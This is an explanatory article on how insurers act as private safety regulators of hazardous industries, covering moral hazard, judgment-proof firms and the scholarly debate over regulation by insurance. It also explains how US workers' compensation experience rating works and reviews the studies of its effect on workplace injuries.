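# Insurers as private safety regulators of hazardous industries

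## How insurance can raise or lower a firm's spending on safety

Some insurers do work that most people associate with government inspectors. An insurer that covers boiler explosions, factory injuries or reactor accidents loses money whenever one happens, so it may send engineers to inspect the plant, insist on repairs, charge careless firms more, or refuse to insure them. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. The main cases are steam boilers, nuclear power and workers' compensation, the cover that American employers buy for injuries to their staff. Since the early 2020s, scholars have also asked whether insurers could regulate the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the same way.

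Insurance can also make firms less careful, because a firm has less reason to prevent an accident that someone else will pay for. Whether insurance raises or lowers spending on safety depends on what the insurer can observe, how it sets premiums, and how much the firm could have paid without insurance.

### Premiums, expected loss and moral hazard

An insurer collects a premium and in return pays for certain losses if they occur. The premium starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss in a year times its size, added together. A warehouse with a 1% yearly chance of a 10 million dollar fire has an expected loss of 100,000 dollars. The insurer charges more than that to pay its staff and earn a profit. Customers accept the higher price because they prefer a small certain loss to the risk of a large one. Abraham (2015), in *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance,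 and the Limits of Regulation*, calls this preference the heart of insurance. The insurer can carry the risk more easily than a single customer can, because fires across thousands of warehouses average out to a fairly steady yearly bill.

Property insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own plant and, in some policies, its lost income. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any accident it causes, while under the negligence rule it must pay only if it took less care than the courts require. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

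Moral hazard means that a firm has less reason to take care once an insurer bears its losses. It is a greater concern with liability insurance, because the law makes firms pay for the harm they cause partly to deter them from causing it. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), recounts that people at the start of the nineteenth century would have thought such insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it outright. But by 1990, liability insurers were making about 93.5% of all liability payments in the United States. Most American firms therefore feel pressure from the courts through the terms of their insurance policies.

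Moral hazard is probably worse in liability insurance than in property insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the reason: an accident that hurts the policyholder brings pain and disruption that no policy makes good, so some motive for care survives. When the victims are strangers, that motive is missing. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a professional interest in the subject.)

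### One precaution and four firms

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do 100 million dollars of harm to the neighbours and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A second shut-off system would cost 0.5 million dollars a year and cut the probability to 1%. Expected harm would fall from 2 million dollars a year to 1 million. That saves society twice what the system costs, so the plant ought to have it.

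In the first case, an uninsured firm with ample assets operates in a country with strict liability. It would pay the whole 100 million after an accident. The system saves the firm 1 million a year in expected payments, so the firm buys it.

If the firm has only 20 million in assets, an accident takes all of it and bankrupts the firm, and the victims go without the other 80 million. The shut-off system costs 0.5 million but lowers the firm's own expected loss by only 0.2 million, from 0.4 million to 0.2 million, so the firm does not install it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. The negligence rule does not change the firm's decision here. If the courts treat the system as part of due care, a firm that installs it owes nothing, so the gain rises to 0.4 million, which is still less than the system costs.

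A third firm buys full liability cover at a flat premium of 2 million. The insurer never visits, so the premium is the same whether or not the firm installs the safety system. Insurance has therefore removed the firm's financial reason to install it, as early critics feared, and the firm would decline the system however rich it was.

The fourth firm has the same cover from an insurer that sends an inspector and charges a premium of 2 million without the safety system and 1 million with it. The system costs 0.5 million and saves the firm 1 million, so the firm installs it. The firm's own wealth hardly affects this decision, as long as it can pay the premium, because it owes the premium every year whether or not there is an accident.

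| Firm | Yearly cost without the system | Yearly cost with the system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay in full | 2.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | Invests |
| Uninsured, 20 million in assets | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | Declines |
| Full cover, flat premium | 2.0 | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 | Declines |
| Full cover, premium follows inspection | 2.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | Invests |

*Expected costs to the firm in millions of dollars a year. Premiums here equal the expected loss, with nothing added for the insurer's expenses.*

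A firm with 20 million in assets would never choose the last row's combination of full cover and the shut-off system, which costs it 1.5 million a year. Without insurance, its expected accident costs are only 0.4 million a year. The difference is the cost of harm that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, derives the same result in general terms. This result is the usual argument for making liability insurance compulsory in hazardous trades, though the evidence on that policy includes failures.

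The judgment-proof firm also keeps plants open that cost society more than they earn. Suppose the chemical plant earns 1 million a year before accident costs. Even with the safety system in place, it costs society 1.5 million a year, so it should close. The firm keeps it open because it considers only the 0.4 million it bears itself. A premium that reflected the full harm would lead the firm to close it.

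### The general form

Shavell's notation makes it easier to see what the four cases have in common. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. Society wants the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)h.

An uninsured firm with assets *y* can lose no more than it has, so it minimises

x + p(x)min(y, h).

If *y* is smaller than *h*, the firm spends too little on care, and the poorer it is the less it spends. Now add insurance. Write *π* for the premium and *b* for the part of an accident's cost that the firm still bears itself. The firm minimises

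x + π + p(x)b.

With full cover, the firm bears none of the loss itself (*b* = 0). If the premium is also flat, the firm minimises its costs by spending nothing on safety (*x* = 0). If the insurer can observe care, it charges a premium equal to the expected harm, *π = p(x)h*, and the firm again minimises the same total as society would: spending on safety plus expected harm. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell 1979) is organised around the distinction between care that the insurer observes and care that it does not. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) extends the analysis to firms that must pay for harm to others.

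Suppose the policy pays *c* after an accident. If the insurer observes the firm's care and prices it, a reduction in the probability of an accident is worth its size times *(b + c)* to the firm. The *b* part comes from risking less of its own money, and the *c* part from a lower premium. If the insurer observes nothing, the premium stays the same, and the same reduction is worth only its size times *b*.

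In the chemical plant example, spending 0.5 million to cut the probability of an accident by one percentage point is worthwhile only if more than 50 million is at stake. If the firm with 20 million in assets buys a 20 million policy, only 40 million is at stake, so the cut is worth 0.4 million. The firm still declines to spend the money, even if the insurer inspects and prices the risk perfectly. A careful insurer is therefore not enough unless the cover is large relative to the harm.

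Insurers can also encourage care without inspections by leaving part of the loss with the customer. In an example from Shavell, a precaution costs 1,000 dollars and lowers the chance of a 100,000 dollar liability from 10% to 7%. With full cover, the customer has no reason to take it, so the fair premium is 10,000 dollars. With 60,000 dollars of cover, the customer bears the other 40,000. The precaution then lowers the customer's expected loss by 3% of 40,000, or 1,200 dollars, so the customer takes it. The insurer, expecting this, can charge 7% of 60,000, or 4,200 dollars. A customer who dislikes risk may well prefer the smaller and cheaper policy, though one who dislikes it strongly enough will want more cover and take less care.

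Partial cover encourages a firm to spend on safety only if the firm has enough assets to bear its share of the loss. The owner of the chemical plant would have to bear more than 50 million of the loss before the shut-off system paid for itself, which a firm with 20 million cannot do. Charging such a firm a flat premium slightly weakens its incentive to take care, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard.

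The insurer could instead check only after an accident whether the precaution was in place, and refuse to pay if it was not. Shavell shows that this gives the right incentive when the policyholder could pay for the full harm itself, but it too can fail with a judgment-proof firm. Skipping the system would save the owner of the 20 million dollar firm 0.5 million for certain, while the 2% chance of losing everything amounts to an expected loss of only 0.4 million. The owner therefore gains by skipping it, and the victims of an accident have neither the protection of the precaution nor the insurance money. For such firms, the insurer has to inspect before an accident.

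In Shavell's basic model, selling liability insurance leaves society better off even when insurers cannot observe policyholders' precautions and care declines, because policyholders gain protection from risk and victims are fully compensated either way. Full compensation is a strong assumption. Shavell says the argument needs modifying where injurers are judgment-proof, as they are in an industry whose firms can cause more damage than they are worth.

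### What insurers can do about it

The best-known catalogue of insurers' methods is by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a shorter version with many examples. The tools that matter most for hazardous industries are these:

- An insurer can charge less to firms that take precautions or have few past claims, as American car insurers did when they gave discounts of often 20% for an anti-theft transmitter.
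- It can inspect, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to see how an operator has built a landfill and disposes of waste.
- It can write a precaution into the policy as a condition, so that a firm without it obtains no cover or loses what it has.
- It can refuse to insure a firm at all.
- It can set a deductible, a first slice of every loss that the policyholder pays itself.
- It can pay for safety research, usually together with its competitors; American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models.
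- It can lobby the government for stricter rules, as the same insurers did for airbags.

Most of the tools insurers use to influence safety require them to find out what the insured firm is doing. The deductible is the exception, which explains both its popularity and its weakness. Refusing to insure a firm is an extreme form of pricing, and it has real force only where the law, a lender or a customer requires the firm to be insured.

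Insurers give advice as part of several of the tools, but the simple model leaves this out because it assumes that a firm knows its accident probabilities. A plant manager knows whether the plant has a second shut-off system, but may have no idea whether it cuts the risk by half or by a tenth. An insurer with claims from hundreds of plants may know. Ben-Shahar and Logue emphasize that although economists usually treat the policyholder as better informed, the insurer often knows more about the value of a precaution. Large firms whose risks are already well spread still buy insurance, and Trout attributes this partly to the insurer's skill in preventing losses and handling claims.

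### Why an insurer would reduce the risk it sells

Insurers depend on risk for their business, since no one would buy fire insurance if there were no fires. Their efforts to reduce risk can therefore seem odd at first.

The condensed *Outsourcing Regulation* gives two reasons why an insurer would promote safety anyway. First, once the firm has paid its premium, the insurer bears the covered losses, so it keeps the savings from preventing accidents until the policy comes up for renewal. Second, an insurer that can identify cheap precautions wins customers from competitors that cannot. Suppose one insurer offers the chemical plant full cover for 2 million with no safety conditions, and another offers the same cover for 1 million if the firm installs the shut-off system for 0.5 million. A firm that needs full cover takes the second offer because it pays 1.5 million in total.

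Insurers can also have a reason to want risk to persist. If they add a fifth to the expected loss for expenses and profit, the careless plant brings in a margin of 400,000 dollars and the careful one 200,000. A single insurer willingly accepts the smaller margin because it would otherwise lose the customer, but insurers as a group might prefer that the precaution had never been discovered. Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* centres on this contrast, arguing that each insurer has a short-term interest in lower risk among its own customers, while the industry has a long-term interest in risk persisting. It adds that an insurer can also cut its costs by not paying claims, which makes nobody safer. How often insurers behave in these ways is an empirical question. Their incentive to prevent losses is clearest when they have already sold a policy with a high limit and would certainly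 have to pay for the accident it covers.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue ask whether a government or an insurer is likely to be better at deciding which precautions are worth taking and checking that firms take them. They argue that officials have weak incentives, since nobody pays them by results and no market punishes their errors. Agencies inspect only a small sample of what goes on, and courts learn only what the two sides present in the few disputes that reach them. An insurer routinely collects data, and if it misjudges a risk it loses money and may eventually go out of business.

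Ben-Shahar and Logue also think that a price is often better than a rule. If a regulator orders every chemical plant to fit a second shut-off system, the order covers an awkward old site where the system would cost 1.5 million a year as well as sites where it costs 0.5 million. An insurer that instead takes 1 million off the premium for fitting the system leaves the choice to the firm. The firm with the awkward site pays the higher premium and goes without the system, which is the right outcome because the system would cost more there than the harm it would prevent. The premium is therefore close to a tax on expected harm. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that insurers always do better than agencies and courts, and they accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's and that the profit motive does not solve every problem.

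In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that supporters of the "regulation thesis", their name for this line of work, greatly overstate what insurers achieve. They accept that insurers use deductibles, conditions and similar devices, but think these mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. An insurer that reduces this carelessness has, in their view, limited some damage, but it is a mistake to call that regulation or loss prevention. Making policyholders safer than they would have been without insurance is much harder, and they see little evidence that insurers often do it. Avraham and Porat read the article's evidence as pointing to a net negative effect.

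The two sides disagree about facts, and they also make different comparisons. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government agencies and courts, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare a firm with insurance to the same firm without it. Both could be right about the same industry, because its insurers might know more than government agencies do, yet its firms might still have been more careful with their own money at risk.

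Trout compares insured firms with the same firms as they would be without insurance, including whatever already makes them careless. The net safety effect, which Trout calls the "net regulatory effect", is the harm averted by the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, minus the harm added by moral hazard. When it is positive, insurance has made the industry safer than it would have been uninsured.

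In the chemical plant example, the rich firm would have installed the safety system without insurance, leaving an expected harm of 1 million a year. Flat cover raises this to 2 million, and an insurer that inspects brings it back down to 1 million. The inspection only offsets the moral hazard, so the net safety effect is zero, and "damage control" describes it fairly. The firm with 20 million in assets would not have installed the system even without insurance, so its expected harm starts at 2 million and cover does not raise it. The same inspection lowers that harm to 1 million, a net safety effect of 1 million a year.

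Insurance can improve a firm's spending on safety only if the firm would have spent badly without it. If every firm could pay for all the harm it might do and knew its risks, even the best insurer could only match the decisions firms would make uninsured. The textbook problem is that a firm may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm it causes, but Trout lists several others. A firm may expect the government to bail it out. It may underspend on safety research because its rivals would copy the results for free. Or its managers may be overconfident. A manager who believes that the shut-off system cuts the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% values it at 0.1 million and turns it down in good faith. If installing it lowers the premium by 1 million, the manager will install it even if that belief doesn't change.

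Trout also expects much less from insurers where the victims are the firm's own customers, since people who learn that a product is dangerous stop buying it or pay less for it, which gives firms a reason to be careful even without insurance. The best prospects are large, rare accidents that harm outsiders, such as a reactor meltdown or an oil spill. Trout draws these conclusions mostly from economic theory and does not estimate how large any of the corrections would be. Theory gives the conditions under which insurance could improve safety overall, but whether it does in a particular industry depends on how much insurers know about the firms they cover. The cheapest information for them to get is each firm's claims history.

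## How experience rating turns past claims into premiums

Workers' compensation insurers in the United States apply published formulas to each firm's claims history, so anyone can work out how much an accident will raise an employer's premiums. Their policies, which most employers must buy, pay the medical bills and part of the lost wages of employees whose work injures them or makes them ill, whoever was at fault.

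### From payroll to premium

Insurers sort employers into classes by trade. Each class has a rate per 100 dollars of payroll, based on the average losses of all the employers in it. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates experience ratings for most states, and its guide *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of a roofing company. The company pays its roofers 200,000 dollars, at a rate of 63.17 dollars per 100, and its office staff 70,000 dollars, at a rate of 0.75. Its base premium is therefore 126,865 dollars. The insurer multiplies this by the experience modification, which is 1.00 for a firm with an average record for its kind and size. The roofing company's poor record gives it a modification of 1.25, so it pays 158,581 dollars.

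Roofing is an extreme case. The California Department of Insurance (2026) adopted an average advisory rate of $1.65 per $100 of payroll, effective September 2026, but insurers may set their own rates.

The class rate alone gives a firm almost no reason to be careful, because if one roofer among thousands buys better harnesses, the class average barely moves. Insurers have their own reason to go beyond class rates, since with those alone they could seek out the employers with low costs and avoid the rest. Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries (L&I), which runs that state's insurance fund, describes its version of the modification as a prediction of a firm's future claims. California's insurance code also requires a rating plan to provide adequate incentives for loss prevention, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* The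 best predictor of future claims does not always give the strongest incentive, and most of the rules in these plans are meant to improve prediction.

### Credibility

In its simplest form the experience modification is

M = Z(A/E) + (1 − Z),

where *A* is the firm's actual losses, *E* is the losses expected of an average firm with the same trade and payroll, and *Z* is credibility, the weight from 0 to 1 that the actuary gives to the firm's own record. Take a manufacturer with a base premium of 150,000 dollars a year and expected losses of 100,000 a year. Its actual losses averaged 150,000 and its credibility is 0.3. The modification is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.15, and the premium is 172,500 dollars. Losses 50% above expectation have raised the premium by 15%.

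Actuaries give a firm's past claims only partial weight because a bad record may be bad luck. L&I explains this with baseball. If the average player hits 0.250, hitting 0.300 over 3,000 attempts is better evidence of skill than hitting 0.500 over six. An average player has about a 17% chance of hitting at least 0.500 in six attempts, but almost no chance of hitting at least 0.300 in 3,000.

If injuries happen at random, a small firm that should expect one claim in three years has a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so an ordinary small firm will often look very safe or very dangerous. A firm that should expect 100 claims will have between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, so a count of 150 almost certainly means that its workplace is more dangerous than average. L&I measures size by expected losses, so it gives little weight to the claims record of even an employer with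 a large staff if the work is safe.

Credibility also determines what share of a precaution's benefit the firm keeps. Suppose the manufacturer fits machine guards that cut its losses by 20,000 dollars a year. *A/E* falls from 1.5 to 1.3 and the modification from 1.15 to 1.09, which cuts the premium by 9,000 dollars a year. Each dollar of prevented losses cuts the premium by *Z × P/E*, where *P* is the base premium. Here that is 0.3 × 1.5, or 45 cents.

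A small firm with a credibility of 0.05 and the same ratio of premium to expected losses saves 7.5 cents in premium for each dollar it cuts from its losses, so cutting losses by 20,000 dollars a year saves it only 1,500. If the guards cost 5,000 dollars a year, the manufacturer gains by fitting them, but the small firm does not unless fewer injuries also save it money elsewhere, for instance by reducing lost output. An insurer that inspected the guards and knew how much they would reduce losses could take the full 20,000 off either firm's premium, as the inspecting insurer did for the chemical plant.

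### Why ten small claims cost more than one large one

Real plans do not treat all losses alike. NCCI compares two similar employers, one with a single $50,000 claim and one with ten $5,000 claims. It expects higher future costs from the second, since any of those ten accidents could have turned out much worse. The cost of an accident depends largely on chance. The death of a young worker with a spouse and three children costs an insurer far more than the death of an older worker with no dependants, though the hazard may have been identical. California and Washington therefore charge the employer an average figure for a death.

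NCCI therefore splits each claim in two. The part up to a "split point", which was 18,000 dollars in most states in 2021, is the primary loss, and the rest is the excess loss. A limit on each claim, 250,000 dollars in NCCI's example, removes anything above it from the calculation. The modification is then

M = (Ap + W·Ae + (1 − W)·Ee + B) / (E + B).

*Ap* and *Ae* are the firm's actual primary and excess losses, and *Ee* is its expected excess losses. *W* is a weight that grows with the firm's size. *B*, which NCCI calls ballast, is added to the numerator and denominator to keep the result close to 1.00.

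In NCCI's sample worksheet, a firm's losses were 100,569 dollars, 43% below the expected 176,190, yet its modification is 1.00. Its primary losses were 68,584 dollars, above the expected 56,172. Its excess losses were only 31,985 dollars against an expected 120,018, but *W* is 0.14, so a dollar of primary loss moves the modification about seven times as far as a dollar of excess loss. The same firm would have had a modification of 0.77 if it had instead had one claim of 50,000 dollars, and 0.90 if it had had ten claims of 5,000.

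NCCI has since changed these limits. SAIF, a workers' compensation insurer in Oregon, describes the new ones in *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*. Split points now differ by state and are set so that about 40% of expected losses count as primary. The limit per claim is set at the 95th percentile of claims involving lost working time. The insurance broker Gallagher says the change happened in 36 states between November 2023 and August 2024.

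### The plans in California and Washington

California has its own plan, which the Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau (WCIRB) administers for the state. Since 2017, WCIRB has given no weight at all to a firm's actual excess losses; before then, the weight ran from zero for very small employers to 78% for the largest. The formula in WCIRB's *California Workers’ Compensation Experience Rating Plan—1995* (2024) is simply

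M = (Ap + Ee) / E.

The primary part of a claim is the amount up to a threshold, which ranges from $4,500 to $75,000 and rises with the firm's expected losses. WCIRB disregards the first $250 of a claim. If a firm has only one claim in the three years, that claim can add at most 25 percentage points to the modification. An employer cannot have a claim removed by showing that it was not morally responsible for the accident.

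Firms below a certain size have no modification. In the 2024 edition, a firm needed expected losses of 10,400 dollars over three years to receive one. A dairy farm reached that threshold with a payroll of about 100,000 dollars a year, but a film producer, whose staff get hurt much less, needed about 570,000. The threshold later rose to 10,800 dollars, and the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of Proposed Action and Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) set out a proposal to raise it to 11,700 from September 2026.

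The 2024 figures show how much one claim costs employers of different sizes, again assuming the base premium is 1.5 times expected losses.

| Expected losses over three years | Base premium per year | Extra premium after a claim of 50,000 | Extra premium after a claim of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,400 | 5,200 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 300,000 | 150,000 | 44,600 | 44,600 |
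| 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 74,600 | 104,600 |

*In dollars, for a California employer with no other claims. The extra premium is the total over the three years in which the claim counts.*

The largest employer in the table pays more in added premiums for the 50,000 dollar claim than the claim cost, while a firm that only just qualifies for experience rating pays about 8% of the claim. A dairy farm of that smaller size has an experience modification of 0.85 after three years without a claim and about 1.10 after one serious claim.

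Washington has no size threshold. L&I rates every firm that has reported working hours, and protects small firms by giving their losses low credibility. An earlier table from the Washington State Legislature gave firms with expected losses below about 5,900 dollars a credibility of 12% for primary losses and 7% for excess losses. L&I applies the simple formula's weighting to primary and excess losses separately, adds the two results, and divides by expected losses.

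Washington also has no sharp split point. Under the rule in the Washington State Register (2025), a claim of up to 28,180 dollars is entirely primary. For a larger claim of total cost *T*, the primary part is

70,460 × T / (T + 42,280).

The primary part of a claim, which carries the most weight, is about 49,500 dollars for a claim of 100,000 dollars and about 63,700 dollars for a claim of 400,000 dollars. The second claim is four times as large, but its primary part is less than a third larger.

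### The delay before a precaution pays

A modification uses three years of claims, but not the most recent three. In California, the modification for a policy year depends on the policy years that began two, three and four years earlier. For example, modifications for September 2025 to August 2026 generally use policies from September 2021 to August 2024 (WCIRB, 2025). NCCI's plan has the same gap because insurers do not have to report a policy's losses until 18 months after it begins. Washington's three years end 18 months before the rating year.

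L&I describes this window as a compromise. A longer one would contain more claims, so luck would affect it less, while a shorter one would better reflect how the firm works now. The gap at the end gives insurers time to find out how serious each injury is.

If the manufacturer fits machine guards at the start of a policy year, its premium therefore does not fall in that year or the next. It falls by 3,000 dollars in the third year, when the three years of claims used to set the premium include one year with the guards. The reduction grows to 6,000 dollars in the fourth year and reaches the full 9,000 from the fifth. Because the guards cost 5,000 dollars a year, total savings do not exceed total spending until the seventh year. A manager who expects to leave before then, or who is short of cash, may reasonably decide against them.

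The delay would also give a firm with a bad record a reason to close and reopen under a new name. To prevent this, WCIRB keeps using the old record unless the previous owners retain less than half the business and either its operations or its workforce has changed substantially. NCCI combines the records of businesses that share a majority owner.

### Which hazards the premium reaches

Suppose the manufacturer is in California and can afford only one of two precautions. Machine guards would prevent four injuries a year costing 5,000 dollars each. A better crane would lower the yearly chance of a 2 million dollar injury from 2% to 1%. Either would cut expected losses by 20,000 dollars a year and, under the simple formula, premiums by an average of 9,000. Under California's formula, once the delay has passed, the guards would save 28,500 dollars a year in premiums and the crane about 450, because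 WCIRB counts 4,750 dollars of each small claim but at most 29,750 of the large one.

This makes sense as prediction, since one terrible injury is a poor guide to next year's claims, but it gives the manufacturer very little reason to buy the crane. Most firms with such a crane will go many years without an accident, so insurers cannot tell from the firms' records which of them are dangerous. Actuaries need other methods to price hazards like these. If an explosion hurts people living nearby, workers' compensation does not pay them, so their losses never enter the modification.

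Experience rating works best for injuries that a large employer sees every month, such as cuts, falls and strained backs, and less well for diseases that develop slowly. If workers breathe a solvent in 2026 and fall ill in 2046, their claims cannot affect the premiums the firm pays in the late 2020s. At a 10% discount rate, an extra 9,000 dollars of premium due in twenty years is worth about 1,300 dollars today, and the firm may no longer exist by then.

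Even there, the employer gains from anything that lowers recorded claims, not just from preventing injuries. It can contest claims, or pay a doctor's bill itself and report nothing. To discourage concealment, most states using NCCI's plan count only 30% of a claim that involves medical costs alone. L&I encourages firms to keep injured workers on salary, which can preserve a discount for having no claims for lost wages or lasting disability. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed Quebec employers and found that firms responded to experience rating both by improving safety and by fighting claims (described in *Workplace Injuries and Diseases*, edited by Roberts, Burton and Bodah, 2005). A fall in claims after a firm's premium goes up may therefore overstate the fall in injuries.

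## What experience rating has done to workplace injuries

Firms with high experience modifications have more injuries than firms with low ones, which is expected because actuaries calculate the modification from past injuries. To learn whether experience rating prevents injuries, a researcher has to estimate how many injuries the same firms would have had if their premiums had not depended on their claims.

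### Why the effect is hard to measure

Experience rating affects large firms more than small ones, because a large firm's own claims record counts for more in setting its premiums. A researcher could therefore estimate its effect by comparing injury rates at large and small firms, but size affects injuries and claims in other ways. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, point out that safety may be cheaper per worker in a large firm, which would make experience rating look more effective than it is. Large firms are also more likely to have unions, whose members know their rights and file more claims, and that would make experience rating look less effective.

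Comparing a firm with its own past can mislead because claims depend partly on luck. A firm's modification usually rises after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whatever the firm does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A 2023 study of California by Zhang and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Employers whose modification rose from below 1.00 to above it had about 200 claims per $100 million of payroll two years before the increase, 121 one year before, and 114 in the year of the increase. Claims fell 43% over the whole period, but nearly all of that fall came before the premium changed, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of the higher premium.

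Claims have been falling for decades because of automation and stricter safety standards, so comparing injuries before and after almost any policy would make it seem to have worked.

Nearly all of the studies compare insured firms whose premiums depend strongly on their claims with insured firms whose premiums depend on them weakly or not at all. These comparisons can test whether experience rating makes insured firms more careful than a flat rate does, but not whether those firms are more careful than they would be without insurance, which is what the net safety effect measures. Economic theory also allows for experience rating to have no effect. If workers knew the dangers of each job and demanded enough extra pay to make up for them, a careless employer would already be paying for injuries through wages.

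### Early American studies

When a state raises benefits for injured workers, claims tend to rise because an injury costs the worker less. But an employer whose premium depends on its own claims also pays more for each injury, so it has more reason to prevent injuries. Claims should therefore rise less at firms with stronger experience rating. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (Ruser 1985) tested this prediction on 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979, using firm size as a proxy for the strength of experience rating. The pattern was clear for all injuries combined and less clear for injuries that caused lost workdays.

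Ruser (1991), in *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, followed individual manufacturing establishments from 1979 to 1984. Higher benefits generally led to more lost-workday cases, but the increase was smaller in larger, more strongly rated establishments. This is better evidence than a plain comparison of large and small firms, but it still depends on size, and large firms might react differently to higher benefits for other reasons, such as having a personnel department that contests claims.

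In a 1989 study, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found fewer deaths at work where benefits were higher. Campolieti and colleagues list this study, with Ruser's papers and several others, among those that generally support experience rating. They describe the results on injury severity as mixed and quote two reviewers from the 1990s who remained unconvinced. One of them, Boden, could not conclude that workers' compensation premiums gave employers an effective incentive to reduce hazards.

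### Small employers that become experience-rated

California gives no modification to employers below a certain size, so two firms with almost the same payroll can face quite different incentives. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, and two universities used this threshold in a study for a California state commission. Their preliminary results appear in *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012). The study compared firms that received their first modification with firms that stayed unrated, all within 30% of the threshold, which was then about 8,000 dollars of premium a year.

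The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in claims at the newly rated firms and subtracts the change at the unrated firms over the same period. This removes the effect of a recession or a new safety law that affects both groups equally.

By the third year, the newly rated firms' losses had fallen by 8.4%, 10.8% or 15.7% relative to the others, depending on the statistical model. In the model that gave the lowest figure, most of the fall came from firms that had no claims. WorkCompCentral, a trade news service, later reported the fall as 6% to 9%, figures that may come from the study's final version. It also reported that the commission had recommended lowering the threshold so that more small firms would be experience rated.

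The incentive at the threshold could be very strong. In one example from Neuhauser and colleagues, a single $3,700 claim raised a small employer's premiums by $12,000 over three years. They give the range of modifications for small employers as 0.89 to 1.21. On a premium of $8,000, moving from the bottom of that range to the top would add only about $7,700 over three years, so the employer in the example must have had a larger premium or a wider swing in its modification. Under California's 2024 rules, the cap on the effect of a single claim would have kept the increase well below $12,000.

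Neuhauser and colleagues also checked whether insurers would take past claims into account when the law did not require it. A $10,000 claim in the previous three years raised an experience-rated employer's premium by about 16%. For employers just too small to be experience-rated, insurers could still have charged more after a claim by giving a smaller discount or moving the firm to a more expensive subsidiary, but the same claim raised the premium by only about 0.5%. Insurers therefore added almost no financial incentive for small firms beyond the state's rating plan.

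Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison using policies from 2008 to 2019 in ten industries with fairly high injury rates, covering 5,309 newly rated employers and 2,644 that stayed just below the threshold. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell by 17% at the newly rated firms relative to the others, and the gap persisted for the next two years. The relative drop in the first year was 36% for claims involving lost working time.

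Neither result is statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced either one. The standard errors in the report's appendix imply a 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. Firms this small have few claims. Over four years, 56% of the newly rated employers and 72% of the unrated ones had none. The first-year gap also comes mostly from a rise of about 20% in claims at the unrated firms in the regression, while claims at the newly rated firms hardly changed.

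The lack of statistical significance is mentioned in the report's main text, but not in its executive summary or in the summary that WCIRB (2023) issued with it. WCIRB administers the plan that its own staff were evaluating. Neuhauser and colleagues had a far larger sample, about 380,000 observations, so their estimate of 8% to 16% is the better guide to what happens at the threshold. That estimate is also well within the range consistent with the later data.

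Both studies may understate the effect somewhat. A firm's first modification depends on claims from years when it was still unrated, so owners who expect their business to grow past the threshold have some reason to avoid claims beforehand. The comparison group includes some of these owners' firms.

### When a modification passes 1.00

Zhang and colleagues had much more data for their second comparison. They compared 14,757 employers whose modification rose from below 1.00 to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points, with 226,177 rated employers whose modification did not rise past 1.00.

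To account for regression to the mean, they measured the change in claims from the gap year, the year just before the new modification takes effect. Claims from the gap year are not used to calculate the modification. If the last year used in the calculation was merely unlucky, claims should already have returned to normal in the gap year, so any further fall needs another explanation.

Claim frequency fell further after the increase, by 3% in the first year, 5% in the second and 8% in the third, relative to the comparison group. The probability of having any claim fell by about 2, 4 and 5 percentage points. All of these figures are statistically significant. Claims with lost working time fell by 11% by the third year. The effect grew gradually, which fits the idea that employers need time to change how they work.

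The gap year controls well for bad luck that lasts a single year, but less well for problems that fade slowly, such as a large intake of inexperienced workers. In the gap year, these employers still had about 40% more claims than other rated firms. Managers may also have reacted to the injuries themselves. After an accident that puts three people in hospital, many would buy new equipment even if the premium stayed the same.

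Under California's formula, an employer whose experience modification rises above 1.00 has no more financial reason to prevent a claim than before. The next $5,000 claim adds as much to the premium of an employer at 0.95 as to that of an identical employer at 1.05. If rising above 1.00 does change behaviour, it is probably because managers notice the higher bill or because other people look at the modification.

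Some construction clients accept bids only from contractors whose experience modification is below a set figure, and a modification of 1.25 or more may bring an inspection by the state's safety agency. Of the three industries that Zhang and colleagues analysed separately, construction had the largest response, with claim frequency down 15% relative to other builders by the third year. The falls in manufacturing and hospitality were about 5% and not statistically significant. Losing the right to bid can cost a builder far more than a premium increase, so part of the construction result may be due to the clients' bidding rules.

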